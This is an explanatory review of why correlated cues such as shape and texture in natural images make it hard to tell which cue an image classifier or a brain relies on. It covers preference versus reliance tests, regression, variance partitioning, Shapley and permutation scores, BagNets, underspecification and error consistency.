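# Correlated cues in natural data, and how to tell which one a model or brain uses

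## Shape, texture and the problem of correlated cues

In photographs, an animal's shape and texture are correlated. Animals shaped like cats usually have fur, and animals shaped like elephants have wrinkled skin. A program that names both animals correctly in every photograph may therefore be using shape, texture or a mixture of the two. The same problem arises in brains, where a neuron that fires at pictures of cats may be responding to the shape or the fur, and in text, where sentences that share many words often share a meaning.

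A *cue* is a property of the input that carries information about the right answer. Two cues are *confounded* when they vary together in the data, so nobody can separate their effects. *Shape* means the contours that describe an object's form. Global shape is their overall arrangement, and local shape is the form of the parts. *Texture* is a surface pattern whose statistics are the same throughout a region. The border between shape and texture is not sharp. In Quanta Magazine's *Where We See Shapes, AI Sees Textures*, the neuroscientist Nikolaus Kriegeskorte describes texture as shape at a fine scale. The tip of a cat's ear is local shape and the cat's coat is texture, but a tabby's stripes could count as either, so the result of an experiment depends partly on how the experimenter classifies such features.

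### The systems and the instruments

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units with adjustable connections. During training, the network receives many labelled pictures, and an algorithm adjusts the connections to make wrong answers rarer. The usual training set is ImageNet, which contains more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Training doesn't specify which property of a cat the network should use to identify it. Whatever the network learns to represent internally is called a *feature*, to distinguish it from the cue in the picture.

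Two image-model designs recur in this research. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over the picture, so its first layers respond to local detail such as edges, and only its later layers combine information from distant parts of the picture. A vision transformer cuts the picture into patches and can combine information from distant patches at every layer. A language model is a network that learns from text, typically by predicting the next word.

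To look inside a network, researchers often train a *probe*, a simple and usually linear classifier that reads a property out of the network's internal activity. To study the human brain, they commonly use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen as an indirect sign of neural activity. An *encoding model* is a regression that predicts brain responses from properties of the stimulus or from a network's features for the same picture. In *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) used networks' features to fit encoding models to the fMRI responses of eight people who had looked at natural photographs. They then gave the networks blurred or distorted copies of the photographs and measured how much worse the predictions became.

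None of these tools removes the confound by itself. The example of the cat and the elephant comes from *Naturalistic Computational Cognitive Science* (Carvalho and Lampinen, 2025), which describes two problems with purely natural data. First, the data may be too easy, because the rare cases that would expose a failure hardly affect the average score. Second, confounded cues make it hard to tell which solution a system has found. For example, networks trained on ImageNet rely on texture more than people do, yet perform about as well as people on ImageNet.

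### Four questions about a cue

Someone who asks whether a network "uses" shape may have any of four questions in mind:

- Which cues could solve the task? This is a question about the data, and it has an answer before any network exists.
- Which cues are *decodable*, that is, how accurately can a simple classifier read each one from the system's internal activity?
- Which cue decides the answer when two cues point to different answers? This is *cue preference*.
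- How much does performance on ordinary inputs drop when a cue is missing? This is *cue reliance*.

An invented network shows how far apart the answers can lie. Its task is to sort 100 photographs, 50 of cats and 50 of elephants. Every elephant is grey and no cat is; every cat is indoors and every elephant outdoors. The outline is clear in all 100 pictures, but the surface is legible in only 40, because the other animals are too far from the camera. The network discards colour at its first layer. It then computes an outline signal *s*, which is +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant; a surface signal *t*, which is +1 for fur, −1 for wrinkles and 0 where the surface is illegible; and a background signal *b*, which is +1 indoors and −1 outdoors. Its answer depends on

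score = *s* + 2*t* + 0·*b*

A positive score means "cat", a negative one "elephant", and at zero the network guesses.

| Cue | Photographs it could settle alone | Decodable? | In conflict with a clear outline | Accuracy lost without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | 100 | yes | – | 30 points |
| Surface | 40 | yes, where legible | surface decides | none |
| Background | 100 | yes | outline decides | none |
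| Colour | 100 | no | outline decides | none |

When the network is given a cat's outline with sharp elephant skin, it computes 1 − 2 = −1 and always answers "elephant", so it is a texture network by the test of preference. But blurring the surface in all 100 photographs leaves accuracy at 100%, because the outline is enough. Removing the outline instead lowers accuracy to 70%, because the surface determines the answer in only 40 pictures and guessing gets about half of the other 60 right. The network is therefore a shape network by the test of reliance, and both descriptions are correct. The surface still affects the score, even though its entry in the last column is zero. In 40 pictures it contributes twice as much as the outline does, and removing it leaves accuracy unchanged only because the outline gives the same answer.

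A probe can also mislead. If a researcher trained and tested a colour probe on the original 100 photographs, it would score perfectly even though the network discards colour, because the outline signal alone is enough to identify the grey animals. The researcher would need pictures in which colour varies independently of the animal to show that the colour signal is absent. The network does encode the background, but that signal has no effect on any of its answers.

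Real networks may show a similar split between preference and reliance. When shape and texture conflict, a standard ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, follows the texture on 70–80% of trials, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025). In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed cues from ordinary photographs. Their ResNet-50 kept 80% of its original accuracy when they smoothed the texture away, but only 28% when they broke up local shape by cutting the pictures into small squares and shuffling them. They argue that a cue may win a conflict because it is more conspicuous, even if it isn't the one ordinary recognition depends on.

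Jiang and colleagues accept the distinction but dispute the measurement, because shuffling may destroy more of what separates the categories than smoothing does. When they compared blur with a different shape distortion at matched estimates of damage, the order reversed for all five CNNs they tested. Which cue these CNNs rely on more is still disputed, but neither side treats a conflict test as the way to settle it. Some authors now word their results accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026), for example, reports a training method that makes networks follow outlines in conflict tests, but it calls the effect a shift of preference and does not claim a strict reduction in reliance on texture.

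### Artificial, natural and altered natural stimuli

All of these questions, except which cues could solve the task, require experimenters to choose what to show the system. They cannot show every possible image, because even a screen of 10 × 10 pixels with ten grey levels allows 10<sup>100</sup> of them, as *Characterize neuronal responses to natural movies in the mouse superior colliculus* points out. Visual neuroscientists were arguing over this choice well before deep networks made it a problem for computer scientists.

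Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, argue for studying the primary visual cortex (V1), the first cortical area in the main pathway from the eye, with simple, controlled stimuli such as bars, gratings and random noise. Their central argument concerns reverse correlation, a standard technique in which the experimenter shows a cell a long random sequence of images, collects those that came just before it fired, and looks for what they have in common. If every pixel varies independently, a recurring pattern points to something the cell responds to. In photographs the pixels are correlated, so the collected images also share properties that merely accompany the one that drives the cell. An analyst can correct for this in a simple system, but in a system of unknown design the correction requires an assumption about how the cell computes its response, which is what the experiment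 was supposed to discover.

They also write that by 2005 physiologists had extended the old model of V1 cells in five ways, all discovered with artificial stimuli. These extensions include suppression by stimuli outside the region that drives the cell, and mechanisms that adjust the cell's sensitivity to match the prevailing contrast. They therefore propose that scientists build models with artificial stimuli and test them on natural ones. If a model fails, natural images cannot show what is missing from it, and the experimenter has to go back to artificial stimuli. They make an exception for exploring higher visual areas, where little is known about the circuitry and natural images may be the best or only way to begin.

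Felsen and Dan (2005) made the opposing case in the same issue of *Nature Neuroscience*. *A natural approach to studying vision* argues that natural stimuli are vital because the goal is to understand how the brain processes what animals encounter, and most existing knowledge comes from simple stimulus sets. The worry is that findings from simple stimuli do not carry over to natural ones. Carandini, Demb and colleagues, including Rust, had reviewed evidence on this the previous month. *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?* reports that the best conventional models predicted about 40% of the explainable variance (the part that is not noise) in V1 responses during simulated natural viewing. It also describes an experiment that estimated each cell's tuning separately from gratings, rapid sequences of natural images, and movies that imitated natural viewing. Each estimate predicted responses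 to its own kind of stimulus better than responses to the others.

The disagreement is over how to interpret that 40%. Rust and Movshon attribute such shortfalls to the fitted models, which left out mechanisms that experiments with gratings had already revealed. That is plausible, but they concede that nobody could yet fit the complete model to a single cell, so their explanation was also untested. The review itself fits their explanation less well, since it considers the most likely cause to be an effect of the timing of natural stimuli that nobody had anticipated. A later review by Turner, Sanchez Giraldo and colleagues, *Stimulus- and goal-oriented frameworks for understanding natural vision*, accepts the main premise of each side: features within a scene are often so strongly correlated that it is hard to tie a response to one of them, and models fitted to one kind of stimulus often fail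 on others, especially natural ones.

Recent recordings suggest that results from gratings carry over only partly to other stimuli. Sridhar, Vystrčilová and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling spatial contrast sensitivity in responses of primate retinal ganglion cells*, measured how strongly output cells of the marmoset retina respond to fine spatial structure, first with flickering gratings and then with random noise and a naturalistic movie. The ranking of cell types was broadly similar, but ON parasol cells were far more sensitive to spatial structure in the movie than expected from their responses to the gratings.

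Outside vision, Carvalho and Lampinen collect cases in which a more natural setting changed the result. Mice in a standard two-choice task typically need about 10,000 trials to reach roughly 67% accuracy, whereas mice free to explore a maze with 63 junctions found an efficient route to a reward after about ten rewards. Carvalho and Lampinen acknowledge that the two kinds of learning are hard to compare directly. Another of their cases shows that simplifying an experiment, which is meant to remove ambiguity, can also introduce it. When people learn about only two or three objects at a time, reinforcement learning and a simpler mechanism aided by working memory produce the same behaviour, but with a handful of objects they produce different behaviour.

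Carvalho and Lampinen propose a third option, to be used alongside simple stimuli, which is to alter natural material along the dimension that the hypothesis concerns and leave the rest of its variety intact. Their main example is a set of images in which Robert Geirhos and colleagues combined natural shapes with natural textures, such as a cat with elephant skin. The method also works for other material, as when linguists insert difficult sentence structures into natural stories. In regression terms, it gives an estimate closer to a main effect, which is an average over many circumstances, whereas a single artificial display gives the effect in only one. Movshon and Simoncelli, in *Representation of Naturalistic Image Structure in the Primate Visual Cortex*, seek a similar compromise by using synthetic textures designed to capture key statistics of natural images.

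Unaltered photographs of the cat and the elephant keep the task as the system normally meets it, but they leave outline and skin confounded. A black silhouette on a white ground isolates the outline, but a network trained on photographs may fail on it merely because it has never processed anything similar. This is *domain shift*, a difference between test and training inputs that can lower performance whatever cue the network uses. The cat with elephant skin separates the two cues and keeps much more of a photograph's richness, but it is also unlike anything in the training data. Altering an image also seldom changes only the intended cue. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "texture" in such images includes colour and bits of local contour, and that it fills the background as well as the animal. The experimenter must also choose in advance which dimension to alter, so the experiment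 could miss a network's reliance on something else, such as the sofa behind the cat.

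## Why natural data leave the question open

Suppose that a large collection of photographs shows cats and elephants in equal numbers, and that an annotator has recorded which animal the shape in each picture matches and which animal the texture matches. The shape cue *s* and the texture cue *t* are each +1 for a cat and −1 for an elephant. The cues agree in 95% of the photographs. They conflict in the other 5%, for example because the cat is a hairless breed with wrinkled skin or the elephant is a newborn still covered in hair.

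A pure shape rule answers according to *s*, and a pure texture rule according to *t*. The rules give the same answer on 95 of every 100 photographs, so their accuracies differ by at most 5 points, and by that much only if one rule is right about every conflicting photograph. Suppose both rules are right whenever the cues agree, and the shape rule is right in three of the five conflicts and the texture rule in the other two. The shape rule then scores 98% and the texture rule 97%. A network that scores 97% could be following the texture rule, or following the shape rule with occasional errors.

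Only the 5% of photographs in which shape and texture conflict can distinguish the rules, and they are hard to use. ImageNet has one label per picture, so someone would first have to judge shape and texture separately. A test set of 10,000 photographs would contain about 500 conflicts, or only 50 if the cues agreed 99.5% of the time. The conflicting photographs are also unusual in other ways, so errors on them may come from domain shift.

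### Regression with correlated cues

Counting right and wrong answers discards information, because a network also produces a graded score for each label, and a neuron has a firing rate. The usual way to relate such a response *y* to several cues at once is linear regression:

*y* = *w<sub>s</sub>s* + *w<sub>t</sub>t* + remainder

The weights *w<sub>s</sub>* and *w<sub>t</sub>* say how much the response changes with one cue while the other stays fixed. The two cues here have a correlation *r* of 0.9, since for balanced cues with values of ±1 the correlation is the share of agreements minus the share of conflicts, 0.95 − 0.05. Both are already standardised, with mean 0 and variance 1. If the remainder has variance σ² and is unrelated to the cues, the variance of each estimated weight over *n* photographs is

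σ² / (*n*(1 − *r*²))

Correlation therefore multiplies the variance of each estimated weight by 1/(1 − *r*²), the variance inflation factor. This factor is 5.3 at *r* = 0.9 and 50 at *r* = 0.99. So 1,000 photographs whose cues correlate at 0.9 determine each weight about as precisely as 190 photographs with uncorrelated cues. If the correlation is 0.99, they determine it only about as precisely as 20 would.

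The imprecision is almost entirely in how the effect is divided between the cues, which is the question of interest. Photographs in which the cues agree can be used to estimate only the sum *w<sub>s</sub>* + *w<sub>t</sub>*, because both cues push the response the same way. Estimating the difference between the weights requires photographs in which the cues conflict. With 95 agreements for every 5 conflicts, the estimated difference has 19 times the variance of the estimated sum. A researcher may therefore know very accurately how strongly shape and texture together drive a response and still have little idea how much each contributes. At *r* = 1 there are no conflicts, and the weights are not identified, because weights of 1 and 0, 0 and 1, or 3 and −2 all predict exactly the same responses, and more data of the same kind would not help.

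When *r* is below 1, more photographs help if the linear equation is right. That is a large assumption, because the equation predicts the responses to rare combinations by adding up the separate effects of the cues. For example, one rule could answer "cat" if either cue indicates a cat, and another only if both do. These two rules agree with each other, and with the shape and texture rules, on all the ordinary photographs, but they always disagree with each other on the conflicts. Yet a linear regression gives both the same weights, one half for shape and one half for texture, and only the constant term differs, by 0.1.

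A deep network can represent any of these rules and many others that depend on further cues. Ten two-valued cues make 1,024 combinations, and a collection of photographs may contain very few of them. Natural data contain no cats with real elephant skin, for example. A flexible model's response to a missing combination depends on how its training procedure happened to extend the pattern beyond the data.

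Hooker and Mentch (2019) demonstrated this in *Please Stop Permuting Features* with two inputs whose correlation was 0.9. The correct output was the first input plus a little noise, and the second input was irrelevant. They trained random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees, on 200 points at a time. Where there were data, the forests' predictions did not depend on the second input. In the empty corners, where one input is high and the other low, their predictions depended on both. Small neural networks trained on the same kind of data had a different problem. In the empty corners, their predictions varied much more from one network to the next. So a model that follows the right rule where there are data may follow a different one elsewhere.

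### Dividing up the explained variance

When researchers cannot avoid correlated cues, they often measure how much of the variation in a response each cue can explain, rather than estimating the cues' weights. Neuroscientists widely use a method called variance partitioning to do this with brain recordings. It fits three regressions: one on shape, one on texture and one on both. The variance that shape explains *uniquely* is the variance explained by both cues together minus the variance explained by texture alone. Texture's unique share is calculated the same way, with the cues swapped. The rest of the explained variance is *shared*, meaning that either cue could account for it.

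If a noiseless response uses both cues equally, *y* = *s* + *t*, each cue alone explains (1 + *r*)/2 of the variance, or 95%, and together they explain all of it. Each cue's unique share is therefore 5%, and the remaining 90% is shared. If the response instead uses only shape, *y* = *s*, shape alone explains all the variance, but texture alone still explains *r*² = 81% because it predicts shape. The unique shares are then 19% for shape and 0% for texture, with 81% shared.

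| Response | Unique to shape | Unique to texture | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both cues equally | 5% | 5% | 90% |
| Uses shape only | 19% | 0% | 81% |
| Uses shape only, and shape is measured imperfectly | 8% | 9% | 72% |
| Uses the difference, *s* − *t* | 95% | 95% | −90% |

With perfect measurements, the method distinguishes the two cases, but by small amounts. A cue that contributes half of the response gets a unique share of 5%, which a reader could easily mistake for a minor role. The large shared portion is not evidence that the system uses both cues, because it is nearly as large when only one of them affects the response. The shared portion can also be negative if a response depends on the difference between the cues, because each cue then explains little alone but the two together explain a great deal.

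The third row matters more in practice, because nobody has a perfect measure of an animal's shape. Suppose the experimenter's measure captures 80% of the variance of the shape cue, with errors unrelated to texture. Texture then helps predict the part of the shape cue that the measure missed, so the regression gives texture a unique share of 9%, slightly more than shape, even though the response does not depend on texture. Collecting more photographs makes this estimate more precise but does not correct it. A unique share for texture is therefore convincing only if the shape measure is good, and it has to be very good when the cues are strongly correlated.

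### Attribution scores

The methods so far treat the system as a source of responses. With an artificial network, a researcher can also feed in any input and recompute the output. Attribution methods use this to assign each input a share of the credit for a particular answer. Many of them rest on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of a joint project among its participants. For a model, the calculation starts with the average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, and credits each with the change in the expected output when its value becomes known. Because that change depends on the order in which the inputs are revealed, the calculation averages it over all orders.

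The "expected output" is hard to define because the model needs a value for every input, including those not yet revealed. Conditional, or observational, Shapley values preserve the correlation by averaging over the values that normally accompany the known ones. Interventional, or marginal, Shapley values break the correlation, because the missing values are drawn from the whole dataset regardless of what is known.

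Take a model that outputs the shape cue and ignores texture, *f*(*s*, *t*) = *s*, and an ordinary cat photograph with *s* = *t* = 1. The average output is 0, and the output for this photograph is 1, so there is one unit of credit to divide. If the correlation is respected, revealing the texture first raises the expected output to 0.9, because 95% of animals with a cat's texture also have its shape. Revealing the shape then adds 0.1. In the other order, shape adds 1 and texture adds nothing. The averages are

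shape: (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55

texture: (0.9 + 0)/2 = 0.45

If the correlation is broken, revealing the texture changes nothing, because the shapes come from the whole collection and still average 0. Shape gets a score of 1 and texture gets 0. A model that ignored shape and output the texture cue would have conditional scores of 0.45 and 0.55, so two models that use different cues would have almost the same conditional scores. At a correlation of 1, the scores would be identical.

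Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used essentially this example, with perfectly correlated inputs, to argue that it is a mistake to preserve the correlation when scoring each input's relevance. An animal's properties may influence one another, but the numbers that represent them in a program affect only its output, not one another. To find the effect of one input, an analyst should therefore set it by hand and leave the rest distributed as before. On this view, a score that credits an input the program never uses is wrong. They were objecting to the theory behind SHAP, a popular software package for computing these scores. Its designers had justified it with conditional expectations but approximated them with unconditional ones, and Janzing and colleagues regarded the approximation as the correct method.

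Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defended both interventional and conditional values, for different purposes. They trained a model to predict deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Body mass index got no credit under interventional values, because it was not an input, but got some under conditional values, because it correlates with the inputs. Conditional values are therefore useful to someone who suspects that a model is using a forbidden attribute, such as race, through other inputs.

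In their main comparison, Chen and colleagues tested interventional and conditional values on bank loans and gene activity. The loan example was about what a refused applicant could change. They trained a model on real loans and set each applicant's top-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster when the inputs were ranked by interventional values. This result was close to guaranteed, because interventional values describe the effect of changing one input while holding the others fixed. For the gene example, they took the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They then fitted a lasso, a regression that tends to keep one of several correlated inputs and drop the rest. Conditional values recovered more of the 40 genes, because they passed credit from the genes the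 lasso had kept to the correlated ones it had dropped.

The bank is the better analogy for the question of which cue a given network uses. The network itself is under study, so a score of 0.45 for a texture it ignores is misleading. An encoding model of the brain is closer to the laboratory, because the regression is only a means of learning about neurons and may have divided its weight between correlated cues almost arbitrarily. An interventional score would accurately describe that division. A conditional score would spread the credit more evenly, which represents the uncertainty better but does not show which cue the neurons use.

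*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposed a third version, which uses knowledge of how the inputs cause one another to separate direct from indirect effects. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between versions as controversial.

### The objection from impossible inputs

Critics of breaking the correlation object to the unusual test cases it relies on. The objection applies equally to permutation importance, a simpler and older score. To compute it, an analyst shuffles one input across the data set, so that each case receives the value of another case, and records how much the model's error grows. In the collection of cats and elephants, shuffling the texture raises the share of conflicts from 5% to 50%, so half of the test consists of combinations that were rare in training.

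Hooker and Mentch give the example of a medical model that includes both sex and pregnancy, where shuffling leads the analyst to measure predictions for pregnant men. They also showed that the resulting scores can be badly wrong. In a simulation with ten inputs, two of which had a correlation of 0.9, random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other inputs with the same true effect, and often above an input whose true effect was 20% larger. Linear models trained on the same data kept the right order, because a linear model extrapolates correctly into regions without data if the true relationship is also linear. The problem occurs only when the inputs are correlated and the model is flexible, as is the case in image recognition.

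Alternatives that stay closer to the data are to replace an input with values that are plausible given the other inputs, or to delete the input, train a new model and see how much worse it does. Hooker and Mentch proved that, for a linear model, all such measures are roughly proportional to the input's squared weight multiplied by the part of its variance that the other inputs cannot predict. For two inputs with a correlation of 0.9, that part is 19%. Two important cues can therefore both receive low scores, because each can substitute for the other, and at a correlation of 1 both scores are zero. The most reliable check Hooker and Mentch know of is to remove correlated inputs together and retrain, which measures their joint importance but leaves open how to divide it between them.

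Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, restate the objection and extend it to SHAP. Unrestricted shuffling produces impossible cases, such as retired children. One of their remedies converts each input to a bell-curve scale, predicts it from the others, shuffles only the prediction errors, and converts the result back. In their illustration, with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stay inside the cloud of real ones. They prove that the new data have the same distribution as the old if the inputs are correlated bell-curve variables, each rescaled separately, but that assumption is hard to defend for photographs. Like the other restricted methods, this one measures the information in an input that the other inputs lack.

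Realistic inputs make it hard to tell which of two correlated cues a model uses, because they reveal mainly the little that is unique to each cue. Unrealistic inputs can separate the cues fully, but they introduce domain shift. Retraining the model without one cue doesn't settle the question either, because the new model may use the remaining cue even if the original never did.

The objection is strongest against permutation scores presented as descriptions of how a model behaves on ordinary data. It is weaker against a deliberate experiment, such as showing a network a cat with elephant skin. The network's answer is a fact about that network, and a network that has learned to ignore texture altogether will give the same answer when the skin changes. But if the answer does change, the results from the forests are a reason to hesitate before concluding that the network uses texture on ordinary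 cats.

### Heat maps show places

In a photograph, the inputs are pixels, while shape and texture are patterns across many pixels. An attribution method applied to an image classifier therefore scores each pixel or patch, and researchers usually display the scores as a heat map over the picture. A cat's fur, its outline and the spacing of its ears occupy the same pixels, so a map that highlights the cat shows that the network responds to something there, but not to which feature. Even a bright line along the cat's edge is ambiguous, because the fur also meets the background there.

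Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, provide a clear demonstration, though they had a different purpose. They built BagNets, networks that compute the evidence for every category separately in each small square patch of an image, then average it over the image regardless of where the patches were. A BagNet therefore cannot use an object's global shape. Its heat maps show exactly how much evidence each patch contributes, because the total is the average over the patches. In their examples, most of the evidence still lay around the shapes of the objects, and for animals around eyes and legs. Anyone who saw only the maps might have concluded that the network recognised objects by their form.

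Heat maps help when the competing cues lie in different places. Brendel and Bethge looked for the image patches that gave a model the most evidence for the tench, a large freshwater fish. Many showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers are often photographed holding their catch. A heat map can show whether a model relies on the fingers or the fish. If it relies on the fish, the map cannot show whether the cue is the scales or the outline.

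### How far small patches go

Whether this matters for real photographs depends on how strongly the cues overlap in them. If only global shape could identify most objects, a high score would be good evidence that a network used it. Brendel and Bethge tested that condition on ImageNet with BagNets. They modified a ResNet-50, replacing many of its 3 × 3 filters with single-pixel filters, so that no unit received input from beyond a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels across. Even the largest patch covers only about 2% of the area of an image, which is 224 pixels across.

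Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) compared the results with those of an ordinary ResNet-50 in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, which also introduced the texture-scrambled data set Stylized-ImageNet. The figures are top-5 accuracies, which count an answer as correct if the right label is among the network's five best guesses from 1,000 possible labels.

| Network | Largest region any unit can see | Top-5 accuracy on ImageNet |
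|---|---|---|
| BagNet-9 | 9 × 9 pixels | 70.0% |
| BagNet-17 | 17 × 17 pixels | 80.3% |
| BagNet-33 | 33 × 33 pixels | 86.4% |
| ResNet-50 | no such limit | 92.9% |

Brendel and Bethge themselves reported slightly higher figures for the two larger patches, 80.5% and 87.6%. They also reported that patches of 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, the network whose 2012 success on ImageNet persuaded many researchers to take up deep learning. A network could therefore reach some of the ImageNet scores from the six years beginning in 2012 without using information about how the parts of an object fit together.

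These numbers show that the data contain enough local information to classify most of ImageNet. That answers the first of the four questions about a cue, namely which cues could solve the task. The numbers do not show that ResNet-50 classifies images that way, and its lead of 6.5 points over the largest BagNet may come partly from using the arrangement of parts. Local information also includes local shape. For example, Brendel and Bethge found that BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks.

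Ordinary networks partly resembled BagNets, though the resemblance was weaker in deeper and more accurate networks. VGG-16, another widely used CNN of the time, scored 90.1% on clean images and still scored 79.4% after an algorithm had scrambled each picture while preserving its texture statistics. A second test compared the effects of masking patches of an image one at a time with the effect of masking them all together. In a BagNet, the separate effects must add up to the joint effect if the patches are far enough apart. In VGG-16, they nearly did once the patches were more than about 30 pixels apart, but distant parts of the image interacted more in the deeper and more accurate networks.

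### Equal scores, different networks

If several rules fit natural data, networks trained on the same data may learn different rules and be equally accurate. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) tested this across several fields in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could return many models that do equally well on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. These models may behave very differently on other data, but ordinary evaluation gives no reason to prefer one of them.

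D'Amour and colleagues argue that in many perception tasks the intended cues are sufficient on their own, but the data do not rule out relying on other cues. They call this a lack of positivity, a term from causal inference meaning that some of the combinations needed to separate two causes never occur in the data. This differs from the more familiar explanation for poor generalisation, in which a misleading cue improves predictions on the training data, so the best possible model must use it.

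Their genetic example is the two-cue problem on a large scale. Doctors can estimate a person's risk of a disease from thousands of genetic variants, but neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together and are almost perfectly correlated. The usual practice is to group them and keep one variant from each group. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 predictors of eye pressure by varying which ones they kept. The training data came from British participants, and all the predictors did about equally well on that group. Their performance varied far more on other participants, and a predictor's rank in the British group was only weakly related to its rank in the other group (rank correlation 0.135).

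For images, they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other arbitrary details of training. On average, a copy's first guess was correct for 75.9% of the test images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. Even so, two copies gave different answers on 16% of the images. On strongly pixelated images, the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, and a copy's accuracy on normal images did not predict its accuracy on pixelated ones. On ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings, two copies gave different answers on 51% of the images, compared with 25% for ImageNet pictures from the same categories.

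The image tests do not identify the cues behind the disagreements, since two copies might both rely on texture and still differ about pixelated pictures. An experiment with text comes closer. D'Amour and colleagues made 100 versions of BERT, a language model from 2018, that differed only in their random seeds, and trained them to judge how similar two sentences are. All reached about the same accuracy. The researchers then measured how closely each version's tendency to link occupations with men or women matched American employment statistics. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. The random seed therefore changed how strongly a model used one particular cue, and this difference did not show up in the accuracy scores.

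### Comparing errors picture by picture

Two systems with the same accuracy may still fail on different pictures, and unaltered photographs are enough to find out. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, turned this into a measure called *error consistency*. Two systems classify the same images, and the researcher counts how often both are right or both are wrong. Two highly accurate systems will often both be right by chance, so the measure corrects for that. If the accuracies are *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the agreement expected from independent systems is

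*c*<sub>exp</sub> = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + (1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)

and error consistency compares this with the observed agreement *c*<sub>obs</sub>:

κ = (*c*<sub>obs</sub> − *c*<sub>exp</sub>) / (1 − *c*<sub>exp</sub>)

A κ of 1 means that the systems fail on exactly the same images, and 0 means that their failures overlap no more than chance predicts. The shape and texture rules from the cat and elephant collection have accuracies of 98% and 97%, and they give the same answer on 95% of the photographs. Independent systems with these accuracies would both be right or both be wrong on 95.12%, so κ is about −0.02 and the rules agree about as often as chance predicts. Two networks that both followed the shape rule exactly would have a κ of 1.

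High consistency is necessary for two systems to share a strategy, but it does not prove that they do. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann give the example of two sorting programs that use different procedures but always return the same list. Low consistency is more informative. The same researchers compared sixteen CNNs with human observers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on three kinds of altered image. On the photographs, people and networks were both about 96% accurate at choosing among 16 broad categories. But the networks' errors did not match people's well, and the more accurate networks matched them less. Only two people had classified the photographs, so that part of the evidence is limited.

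By this measure, random seeds appear to matter less than the results of D'Amour and colleagues might suggest. If two copies of ResNet-50 are each right 75.9% of the time and give different answers on 16% of images, their κ must be at least 0.56. Networks can therefore disagree that often and still make most of their errors on the same images.

The measure is also noisier than its early users assumed. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) recalculated published comparisons of 52 models with human observers, resampling the trials to measure how much the values vary. The general gap between people and networks remained, but many of the reported differences between networks could have been due to chance. Even with 400 trials, the 95% confidence interval for κ spans about 0.2, roughly the size of the gap between people and networks. The paper also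 gives κ a more intuitive interpretation for two equally accurate systems, as the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed agreement.

Their analysis shows a problem with natural photographs, because all the information comes from errors and people make few errors on clear pictures. If one system makes no errors, κ is 0 whatever the other does. Klein and colleagues therefore recommend images that people get right about half the time. To lower accuracy from 96% to that level, an experimenter has to blur, distort or otherwise degrade the pictures, which makes them no longer natural.

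κ also does not identify the cue that two systems share. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann could link κ to a particular cue only by using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. On those images, κ between networks and people was about 0.07 for networks that chose the shape 21% of the time and about 0.20 for a network that chose it 81% of the time.

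## Which of several redundant cues a network learns

Training networks on ImageNet cannot show why they learn one cue rather than another, because nobody knows how often shape or texture alone would give the right label. Without knowing that, nobody can calculate how much an ideal learner would rely on each cue. A researcher who constructs a dataset chooses a shape, a texture and a label for every example before drawing the picture, and so controls every correlation among them. The researcher can then change one correlation, train a new network and see whether it learns a different cue.

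Such experiments vary a cue's *predictivity*, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, and its *availability*, which is how easily a network can extract it from the input. A coloured border around every photograph of a cat would be more available than the spacing of the cat's ears, even if both identified cats perfectly. A *shortcut* is a cue that works on the training distribution but fails when its correlation with the intended cue breaks.

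### Three cues before and after training

In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) built Trifeature, a set of 100,000 images. Each image shows one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours, and each combination appears in 100 versions that differ in position and rotation. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by shape, texture or colour, using seven of the ten values of each property. Before and after training, they fitted linear probes to the networks' upper layers to measure how decodable each property was.

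Colour, shape and texture were all decodable above chance before training, when the connections were still random. Colour was the most decodable and texture the least. Training a network to name one cue, with the other two unrelated to the label, made that cue more decodable unless it was already at the maximum. The other two became less decodable but stayed above chance.

Hermann and Lampinen then made two cues redundant, so that, for instance, every triangle was red and every trapezoid orange. Either cue alone was enough to predict the label perfectly, but one always became much more decodable than the other. Colour became more decodable than shape, and shape more decodable than texture, which was also the order before training. In AlexNet, the less decodable cue was even less decodable from some layers than it had been in the untrained network. The matching order suggests that researchers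 could guess which cue a network will learn by measuring decodability before training, but the evidence comes from only three cues in one kind of image.

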